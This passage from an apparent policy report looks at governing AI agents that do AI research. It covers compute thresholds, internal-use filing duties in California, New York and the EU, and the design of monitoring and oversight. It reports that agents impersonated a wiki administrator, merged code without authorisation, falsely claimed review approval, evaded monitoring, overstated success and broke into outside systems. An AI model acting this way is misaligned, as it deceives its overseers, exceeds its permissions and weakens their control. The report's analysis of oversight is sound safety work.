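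Revenue is easy to audit, but it measures sales rather than research. A company that raised billions from investors but sold nothing could avoid the heaviest duties indefinitely. Spending on research compute tracks research more closely, because a search like the one that produced Model B requires chips whether or not the company has customers. The sums at the frontier are so large that the exact threshold hardly matters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

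That total includes the cost of serving customers. Research agents run on the same chips, and in the same way, as agents that answer customers, so a company could book its research agents' running costs as customer service and report only the training experiments as research. It could also move research to a partner firm, although a spending rule could add up affiliates' spending, as California's condition already does for revenue. Anthropic's proposal that companies publish how they allocate their compute would help if an auditor could check the categories.

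Spending rules miss a small team that gets hold of a strong model and improves it cheaply. They also give no signal when something changes. A company above the threshold stays above it through quiet years and through a sudden jump, so the rule needs a second trigger for anything stricter than reporting. What it offers is an early start:

| Trigger | When it would first cover the invented case |
|---|---|
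| 10^26 operations | Never, if the company trains Model B from scratch |
| 10^25 operations | When the company plans the training run |
| Limit on pre-training loss | During pre-training, if the agents' gains are there |
| Capability index | When the company tests Model B |
| Spending on research compute | Before the agents begin their search |

### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are easier to defend if crossing one only triggers a review. Under the previous section's rule for false alarms and misses, a review that does a fiftieth as much harm as a missed danger is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. The number of operations is a crude measure that can justify a review if the threshold is low, but it could never justify a halt on its own.

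Efficiency gains don't make compute irrelevant either. A company with better methods will usually apply them to large runs too, so the most capable models may still be among the largest. If, as Davidson suggests, many innovations help mainly in large runs, a small developer who copies them gains less than the frontier figures imply, and the threshold doesn't have to fall as fast. Sam McCandlish, who disclosed the low training figures alongside Kaplan, still considers compute important for AI research but thinks governments should give more attention to what models can do and how far AI takes part in its own development, 自由時報 reports.

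A compute threshold can miss dangerous models trained with less compute. backslashN worries that international agreements to monitor large computing clusters may already be too late, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26. But a further threefold gain would lower that to about 3 × 10^25, and AI agents are now helping to look for such gains.

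Two alternative triggers for review would miss fewer companies than either one alone. A company would come under review if it planned a training run above 10^25 operations or spent more than a set amount on research compute. Capability tests would then determine whether stricter duties apply. The training-run threshold would cover a newcomer with one big run and a small research budget. The spending threshold would keep a large developer under review even if its agents learned to train the next model with a tenth of the operations.

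## What developers must report about models used only inside the company

Reviewers need to know which models a company has and how it uses them, whatever triggered the review. Customers and outside researchers can examine a model once it is on sale, but before that, governments depend almost entirely on what the company tells them. The internal version may also be riskier. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request.

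### Filing duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. But the law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't require a public report.

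Other clauses in the text, which AGORA reproduces, do cover internal use. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

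New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sends the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. Large developers must also register with that office, which can add reporting requirements by regulation. SB 53 gives California's office no such general power.

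In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet them, and its signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle, including before release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
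| Covers internal use | Yes, for frontier models | Yes, for frontier models with a link to New York | Disputed |
| Main filing | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | The same, plus registration every two years | Safety framework, and a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
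| Frequency | Quarterly, or a schedule the company sets | Quarterly, or a schedule the office accepts | Updates after material changes |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

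The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably worry a company more than the fine.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning in both states. It is the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a company whose agents have produced a year's progress in eight weeks does not have to report it unless the company thinks the gain makes one of the listed outcomes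 more likely.

Congress could still override the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, although a federal standard may follow. The patchwork now includes Illinois (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

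### "Own use" and the research exemption in Europe

The AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and an AI system, a working tool built around a model. Its duties for systems begin when a company sells the system or puts it "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use, but its duties for models begin only when the company places the model "on the market". A developer could therefore argue that a model it has never sold is outside the Act.

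Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) disputes this argument. Before a model can do much work, the company has to connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of a system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. On this reading, the Act's duties for models begin with internal use.

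However, Recital 97 also states that the model duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exception for its research agents. The natural reply is that agents that build the next product are essential to it. The developer might answer that its human researchers could have built the product without them, but later.

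The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research interprets this as the time before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would end once staff start using the model for real work. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research.

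The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Apollo Research borrows from EU chemicals law, where the term means work at laboratory scale, in controlled conditions, that is not aimed at developing a product. Under that definition, a model built to simulate how a fruit fly walks would be exempt, but one that helps to design a company's next commercial model would not. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might choose a broader definition, perhaps one that covers projects as large as CERN's particle collider. Even then, the exemption would be hard to claim for Model B, because the company plans to sell it in ten weeks and so did not build it solely for science.

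Location may matter more, because each of the readings that Apollo Research proposes requires some link to the EU, such as staff who work there or output that someone uses there. A company that kept Model B and everything it produced in California might stay outside the Act until release. Apollo Research calls the question open. Its reading seems better for research agents, but a company could dispute it in good faith until the Commission or a court decides.

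### Three gaps, checked against the texts

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, assessments at fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information. They blame assumptions inherited from product regulation, in which a company first develops a product and then sells it.

Under both state laws, a company is expected to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out. The omission matters less than they suggest, because the word appears only in the list of topics that the published framework must cover, and the duty to send quarterly summaries applies to internal use of any extent.

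The requirement to send a summary of "any assessment" may be a bigger problem, because a company that made no assessment in a given quarter can argue that it has nothing to send. The state can fine a company that ignores its own framework, but the company decides how often the framework requires an assessment.

The scope problem is worse in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model only internally could therefore break the rules for years without facing the ban.

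To illustrate the problem with fixed moments, Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. No single change seems material, so the company files nothing until the quarterly summary, by which time the system may be very different. The EU's Code handles this better in principle, because its signatories must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. But the provider judges what is material, and can judge each small change separately.

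The state laws require a review before extensive internal use of a model, so at least one requirement depends on an event rather than a date. But nobody outside the company hears about the review when it happens. A short notice to the state at that point would take little effort and would close much of this gap.

The laws' texts show the lack of information most clearly. Both states ask for summaries, not the test results behind them, and neither gives its office a way to check the summaries. New York's register will list developers' names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law doesn't require them, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable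 statements made in good faith.

Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish jurisdiction over a company, but need jurisdiction to demand that information. This seems less serious at today's frontier, because the few companies that train the largest models are well known. But regulators still don't know which models those companies are currently using internally.

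### Whistleblowers

Employees are therefore one of the few independent sources a regulator has. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

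Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its directors every quarter. An engineer who runs research agents and notices something odd may not belong to the protected group, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

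The California protections cover dangers from any foundation model, including models below the compute threshold, as long as the company has trained or started training a frontier model. An employee could therefore report a danger from a model for which the company doesn't have to file anything.

### What the company would file on Model B

Suppose the company that made Models A and B counts as a large frontier developer because of an earlier, bigger model. It operates in both states and in the EU, and both state laws are in force. Its required filings then depend on how it made Model B.

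If the company trained Model B from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations, Model B is not a frontier model in either state. The company doesn't have to send a summary during the ten weeks of internal use or publish a transparency report when they end. The only early filing is under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The company would know this when it planned the run. But the Commission would learn from the notice only that a large model is coming, not how much better it will be.

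The next European filing depends on the dispute over own use. If Apollo Research is right, the company places Model B on the market when it builds the model into its internal research system, so the Code's detailed report should be due at the start of the ten weeks. Kwon and Casper accept the same reading of Recital 97 but assume that regulators will mostly receive only the high-level framework for internal systems. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the broad reading, under which a regulator could reasonably ask for the full report.

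If the company instead made Model B by training Model A further, the total could be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, as in the previous section's example, and both states would cover Model B. The company would still file nothing when its agents start using Model B. Its first filing would be the next quarterly summary. If internal use is equally likely to begin at any point in a 13-week quarter, there is a 23% chance that no summary is due during the ten weeks and a 38% chance that the agents finish another eight-week search before the first summary is due.

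The summary might also leave out the most important facts. The company has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to mention that agents discovered the training methods, that Model B is a year ahead of the old trend, or that Model B is now doing research. If the company released Model B, it would publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

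In the EU, this version of Model B counts as a later stage of Model A. If the company had already reported on Model A, it would have to update that report after a material change, and a year's worth of progress ought to qualify as one.

### What a fuller report would contain

A better system would tie the report to the start of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a single format that would suit California, New York and the EU. Whenever a company started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to write a report arguing that the model was safe to use. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

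To limit the work, the report could generally cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model. The proposed indicators include signs of insider threats, which would mostly go to regulators in confidence. For Model B, the company would write its report at the start of the ten weeks, however many operations the training took. The company would still decide what "substantially more capable" means, which is easy to judge for a year's gain but hard for fifty small ones, so a quarterly report would be useful as a minimum.

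Kwon and Casper suggest basing the reporting duty on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, or whether it can access sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Alternatively, the duty could begin once a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. Auditors could check that number more easily, although it may not track the risk closely. Kwon and Casper would also have companies submit evaluation data and methods, not only summaries, and keep records of changes for auditors to inspect.

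METR has published a proposal to better inform the public about loss-of-control risks, and has tried a form of reporting that goes well beyond what the state laws require. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote private reports before it published its general findings.

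METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that METR wants to assess each company as a whole, not one model at a time. This suits research agents because much of the risk comes from how a company combines models, permissions and monitoring. Whether Model B is legally a frontier model also matters less under this approach. In 2025, METR asked the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research, a measurement that neither state's summary requires. But participation in METR's exercise is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline.

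### Secrecy, security and cost

A useful report on Model B would reveal that the company has found better training methods, and perhaps hint at what they are. This information is a legitimate trade secret, and confidential filing is the usual way to protect it. Both states limit access to internal-use reports and exempt them from public records requests. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the error, but the legislature should correct it.

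Security is a more serious objection, because a file describing a company's strongest model and its safeguards would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that transparency can conflict with security, and recommends that companies disclose how they make decisions about scaling up and handling dangerous capabilities without sharing everything about their models. Disclosing only policies is safer, but no one would learn about Model B that way. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drugs already protect sensitive information, so governments can build secure systems, although they would have to hire people who understand the contents of the files.

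Confidentiality can also keep internal-use summaries from people who need them. California expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but unlike New York, it doesn't include the summaries in the list of documents they can share. California's emergency-services office might therefore hold the only government copy of an assessment that AI specialists elsewhere need to see.

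Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Outside researchers need to see the evidence to improve the methods. This is a good argument for publishing test designs and results, but it doesn't require a company to publish its training methods.

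METR's plan to combine company assessments into public, industry-wide ones is a possible compromise, but averages hide exceptions. If one of four companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 25%. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would be more informative, although competitors could often guess whose it was.

For the largest developers, cost is the weakest objection to filing. Ten full-time staff at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. The cost would be a bigger burden for smaller developers, but both states require the quarterly summaries only from companies above the revenue threshold. Money is probably less scarce than the time of the few people who understand a new model well enough to assess it, and a common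 format like the IAPS one would save some of that time.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident

By late May 2026, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some of them impersonated its administrator. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the public learned about it only in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months.

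SB 53 was in force at the time. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The reports about the wiki describe nothing close to these harms.

The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count. The agents deceived the wiki's users, not OpenAI, when they impersonated the administrator. If they also used the wiki to get around OpenAI's restrictions and concealed this from the company, they might have met the deception requirement. But OpenAI would still have had to conclude that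 the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could reasonably have decided that it didn't.

OpenAI therefore probably had no clear duty to report under California law. If it did, the deadline was 15 days after it discovered the incident. If it had noticed on 26 May, when the agents began to use the administrator's name, the report would have been due on 10 June, about twelve weeks before the public found out. The report would have gone to the state confidentially, so the public might not have learned of the incident any sooner.

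New York's law was not yet in force. Its definition is the same, so its 72-hour deadline would have mattered only if the incident qualified. The EU's Code covers serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the company never releases the model. An old wiki is not critical infrastructure. Taking it over might count as a breach, but calling that breach serious would be hard to justify.

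All of these definitions leave out most near misses. Legislators could add a duty to report any case in which a company's agents act on someone else's systems without permission, whether or not they do damage. Many of the reports would be trivial, so a short form and a deadline of perhaps 30 days would be enough. Painter (2026) said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. Under the present rules, they would get that information only if the company volunteered it or an outsider happened to find the wiki.

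## Monitoring AI agents that do research

A company can report what its agents did only if it has a record. Such records are easier to get for agents than for people, because agents produce logs, written reasoning and other intermediate output as they work. Chan and colleagues also point out that agents can be monitored continuously, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. Getting someone to review the records in time is harder than collecting them.

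### What a company can observe

An action log lists the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the responses it got, but not why it acted. The agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text the model generates while it works through a problem. This text may explain the agent's actions, but Chan and colleagues warn that it can be misleading or an after-the-fact excuse. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has access to both the log and the reasoning, according to the trade site IT Brief UK.

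Permissions define what an agent may do without asking, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Version-control software records every change to the code. It can also record changes to training data, but nobody can read trillions of words, so a reviewer has to rely on samples and statistics.

Experiments leave records in the system that assigns jobs to chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the user, type, model and chip-hours of every computing workload. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also reveal experiments that an agent ran and left out of its report. Approval records show who agreed to a change and when. Well-designed records also show what evidence that person had.

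### One change, from suggestion to approval

Suppose that during the eight-week search in the invented case, an agent running on Model A proposes removing a tenth of Model B's training text because that text seems low-quality.

| Step | Record | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suggests the filter | Its instructions and written reasoning | Choose which suggestions to test |
| It writes the filter | The code change and a list of removed documents | Read the code and a sample of the removed text |
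| It trains small models with and without the filter | An entry for every run, including failed ones | Approve runs above a set size |
| It reports the results | The report, with links to the runs | Repeat the analysis for some reports |
| The company adds the filter to the plan for Model B | The approver's name, the time and the evidence | Approve or refuse the change |
| The large run begins | The final settings and any alerts | Sign off the run, and pause it if necessary |

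Most rules about human oversight would focus on the approval in the fifth row, where the approver mainly sees what the agent reported. If the agent ran twelve tests and wrote up the three that favoured the filter, the approver could find the other nine only in the cluster's own log. The sign-off for the large run comes too late to correct this, because it covers hundreds of changes at once.

The approval record should also come from the software the reviewer uses, not from the agent's account of events. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found some in which agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. A reliable record of who approved a change may also matter if a court has to decide who is liable.

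### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing agents' output for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools available for oversight. A company can have plenty of capacity and still leave a gap, because oversight costs money and takes staff away from research.

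Automating research can also make it easier to oversee. Agents that write code and run experiments give researchers more time to check results, although the researchers may well spend that time on new capabilities instead. Agents can help build better oversight tools, and their work will need less checking if they come to make fewer mistakes than people.

Using AI agents for research can also widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it has. Agents write more code and make more decisions per week than people do, and their results may be harder to understand. Researchers who no longer work on the code themselves lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A company may also employ fewer researchers. If progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes.

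Nobody can yet measure the gap as a single number, because people disagree about how much oversight the research needs. Chan and colleagues avoid that disagreement by looking only at changes in the need for oversight. A governance trigger would probably also have to be based on those changes.

### Three times as many changes

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a company's reviewers have a total of 100 hours a week. At first they receive 200 changes a week and spend half an hour on each. One change in ten is consequential, meaning that a mistake in it could spoil a large training run or weaken a safety check. One in twenty has a serious defect, and this rate is the same for consequential changes as for the rest. A half-hour review catches 80% of these defects and a ten-minute review catches 40%. Agents then triple the volume to 600 changes a week, while the reviewers' hours stay the same.

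| Policy | Consequential changes reviewed | Serious defects missed per week | Of these, in consequential changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 200 changes, half an hour each | 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| After: half an hour each for a random third | 33% | 22 | 2.2 |
| After: ten minutes each for all 600 | 100% | 18 | 1.8 |
| After: half an hour each, consequential changes first | 100% | 22 | 0.6 |

If every change needs half an hour of review, the need for oversight has risen from 100 hours a week to 300, and the gap from zero to 200 hours. Reviewing the consequential changes first is the best response, at least if defects in those changes do most of the harm. Even so, the company misses three times as many of these defects as before. To miss no more than it used to, its reviews of consequential changes would have to catch 93% of defects instead of 80%.

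If the company instead reviewed every change quickly, it could truthfully say that a person had reviewed each one, but it would miss three times as many consequential defects as with the other approach.

Tripling is a modest assumption. An eightfold rise, like the one in Anthropic's merged code, would leave less than four minutes per change.

AI can do some of the reviewing. According to the news site TokenFeed, Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the issues that human reviewers missed. At that rate, the number of defects missed by the ten-minute reviews would fall from 18 to 12, which is still six times the original number.

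### What human approval catches at Anthropic

The oversight measurement that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers the company's ability both to oversee what agents do on its systems and to intervene. A company can have oversight without being able to intervene if, for example, somebody reads a complete log of the agents' actions the next morning, when it is too late to stop them.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission at every step. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). By August the approval rate was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The share of dangerous commands that people stop is more informative. *Approval is not oversight*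 (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, cites an Anthropic announcement that included a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89%.

By those figures, the automated check would let through fewer dangerous commands than human review unless agents issued nearly eight times as many under it. But human review may work better inside a company, where a researcher whose own training run might fail has more at stake than a tester clicking through prompts. The comparison also probably favours the automated check, because a dangerous command is easier to recognise than a subtly wrong experiment.

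Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. According to CFA UK's summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had stopped checking each action and instead intervened when something looked wrong.

### OpenAI's automated monitors

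OpenAI has gone further in replacing routine approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 required going outside the sandbox and would previously have needed a person's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked a person.

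A regulator who counted only human reviews would see the share of these actions reviewed fall from 100% to 0.4%. But safety may have improved if the automated reviewer outperforms people by as much as Anthropic's figures suggest.

A separate monitor checks the records of internal coding agents for misbehaviour and passes only suspicious cases to people. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of this traffic, but that figure applies only to the coding agents. No monitoring was running on an unreleased OpenAI model when it later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

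*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a critical security breach seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

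This is a governance trigger inside a company, and it settles the burden of proof in advance by requiring a pause when there is uncertainty. The companies' thresholds for automated research mostly don't settle it. Pausing by default is reasonable here because stopping one workload causes little disruption.

OpenAI requires the new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Since 7 August, it has required monitoring whenever Astra, a stronger model, is used with tools. The new requirement does not cover a less capable research agent doing everyday work, although the older monitor may.

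Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model as opposed to training it. If the monitored workloads use 100 chips, the monitors need about 20 more. If those workloads make up 30% of the company's computing, monitoring adds 6% to the total, so Constantin overstates the amount by describing it as a fifth of the machine. Even if monitoring took a sixth of all research compute (20 chips in every 120), algorithmic progress would be only about 8% slower by Greenblatt's equation from the third section, assuming effective labour stayed the same. That slowdown is tolerable, but a company in a close race would still be tempted to avoid it.

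### Five metrics and how they mislead

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated AI research, of which five bear most directly on oversight.

A company could measure AI's role in high-stakes decisions by adding a short survey to the sign-off for large training runs, compute allocation and deployment. Researchers would report whether AI generated the options, wrote the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and how the AI was overseen. OpenAI states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, and the survey could show how much of the case for each decision AI had written. But the answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

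Software could measure how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens, if staff accept the intrusion. It would count the hours people spent reviewing agents' output, but not how attentive they were or what they thought about away from the computer. In the example above, the count would not change, because reviewers spent 100 hours a week both before and after the volume tripled.

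Retrospective checks come closest to measuring the gap itself. The company takes a random sample of agents' code changes, analyses and training-run logs, records how each was reviewed, and then tracks which defects turn up, when, and how serious they are. This method takes the most effort of the five. Neglect can also make the results look better, since a company that stops looking for defects will find fewer. "Review" may mean anything from a glance to a full audit. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

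A count of subversion incidents covers cases where an AI system tried to undermine the research, such as by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results. For each case, staff record the context, the severity, how they detected it and whether the behaviour seems deliberate or a misunderstanding. The count depends heavily on how hard the company looks. Zhang found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. These were ordinary coding sessions, so the rates may not apply to frontier research. But if a company reports no incidents over thousands of sessions, its detector is probably missing some.

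Permission lists are easier to collect, because a company already has to decide what its agents may do. But they show only what an agent is allowed to do, not everything it can do. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. A list of intended permissions would not have shown this access. People may also grant exceptions freely or approve requests without thinking.

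The lists also change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access had since become routine. Each expansion of access may have been sensible, but a regulator would want to know about it when it happened.

### Which measures could start a duty

The most useful candidate trigger is a fall in the share of consequential changes that a person reviewed. A rule could require a company to notify an external evaluator if that share drops below, say, 90% over two weeks. In the invented case, this would leave six weeks of the search to respond, whereas the capability tests and most filings come only after Model B exists. The AI-led share of the work might hardly change in those two weeks if agents were already doing most of it.

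The rule would have to define "consequential" in advance. Otherwise a company could raise its share by classifying fewer changes as consequential, or by letting agents combine many changes into one. The definition should include changes to training data, reward signals, agents' permissions and the monitors, along with any change that goes into a run above a set size.

As the example showed, quick reviews can keep the share reviewed at 100%, so the rule needs to test whether reviews work. Chan and colleagues suggest controlled experiments in which a company instructs an AI to subvert research in a copy of its working environment, then measures how often the company's oversight systems detect the subversion. Planted defects could test human reviewers similarly. In the example, their catch rate would fall from 80% to 40% when reviews became shorter, while the share reviewed stayed the same.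 For routine changes, the catch rate may be the only figure worth regulating, because it doesn't matter much whether a person or an AI catches the defect.

Giving agents a new permission makes a good trigger because it has a clear date and comes before any harm. A company could be required to give notice when it first lets agents start large training runs or modify their own monitoring without a person's approval. Any gap in monitoring should also trigger a duty, but the rule has to count every type of workload. Otherwise, a company could report nearly full coverage of its coding agents while leaving a test unmonitored.

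Subversion incidents are less suitable for a numerical threshold, because a company could stay below it by looking less carefully. Requiring companies to report each severe incident, whatever the total, would weaken that incentive but not remove it. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments for these incidents and for AI's role in high-stakes decisions, since both could reveal weaknesses or strategy. The state filings described in the previous section don't specifically require either metric.

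These thresholds may also need to change as models do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. In AISI's tests of frontier models before release, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor could therefore cover every workload and still catch less with each new model, so companies should repeat the catch-rate tests whenever they move their agents to a new model.

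Someone outside the company has to check the figures. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions, but a reviewer who sees only the company's report can't tell whether a log is complete.

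monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover all internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the company has good reason to trust them. The last claim matters because developers often build monitors from their own models, which may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI. An evaluator with that access could also draw the sample of consequential changes, a job that would otherwise fall to the company whose duty depends on the result.

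## When to evaluate an AI-built model, and who should do it

Even good records of what a company's agents did don't show what the resulting model can do, so somebody has to test the model early enough for the result to affect a decision. Such tests are usually run shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this was not an adequate way to manage risk, although it still runs pre-release tests, including on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026.

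### Six possible moments

With a thirteen-week training run, the invented case takes 31 weeks from the start of the agents' search to the release of Model B. A rule could require an evaluation at any of these points:

| Moment | Weeks after the search begins | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | 8 | The new methods and any forecast for Model B, but not its actual abilities |
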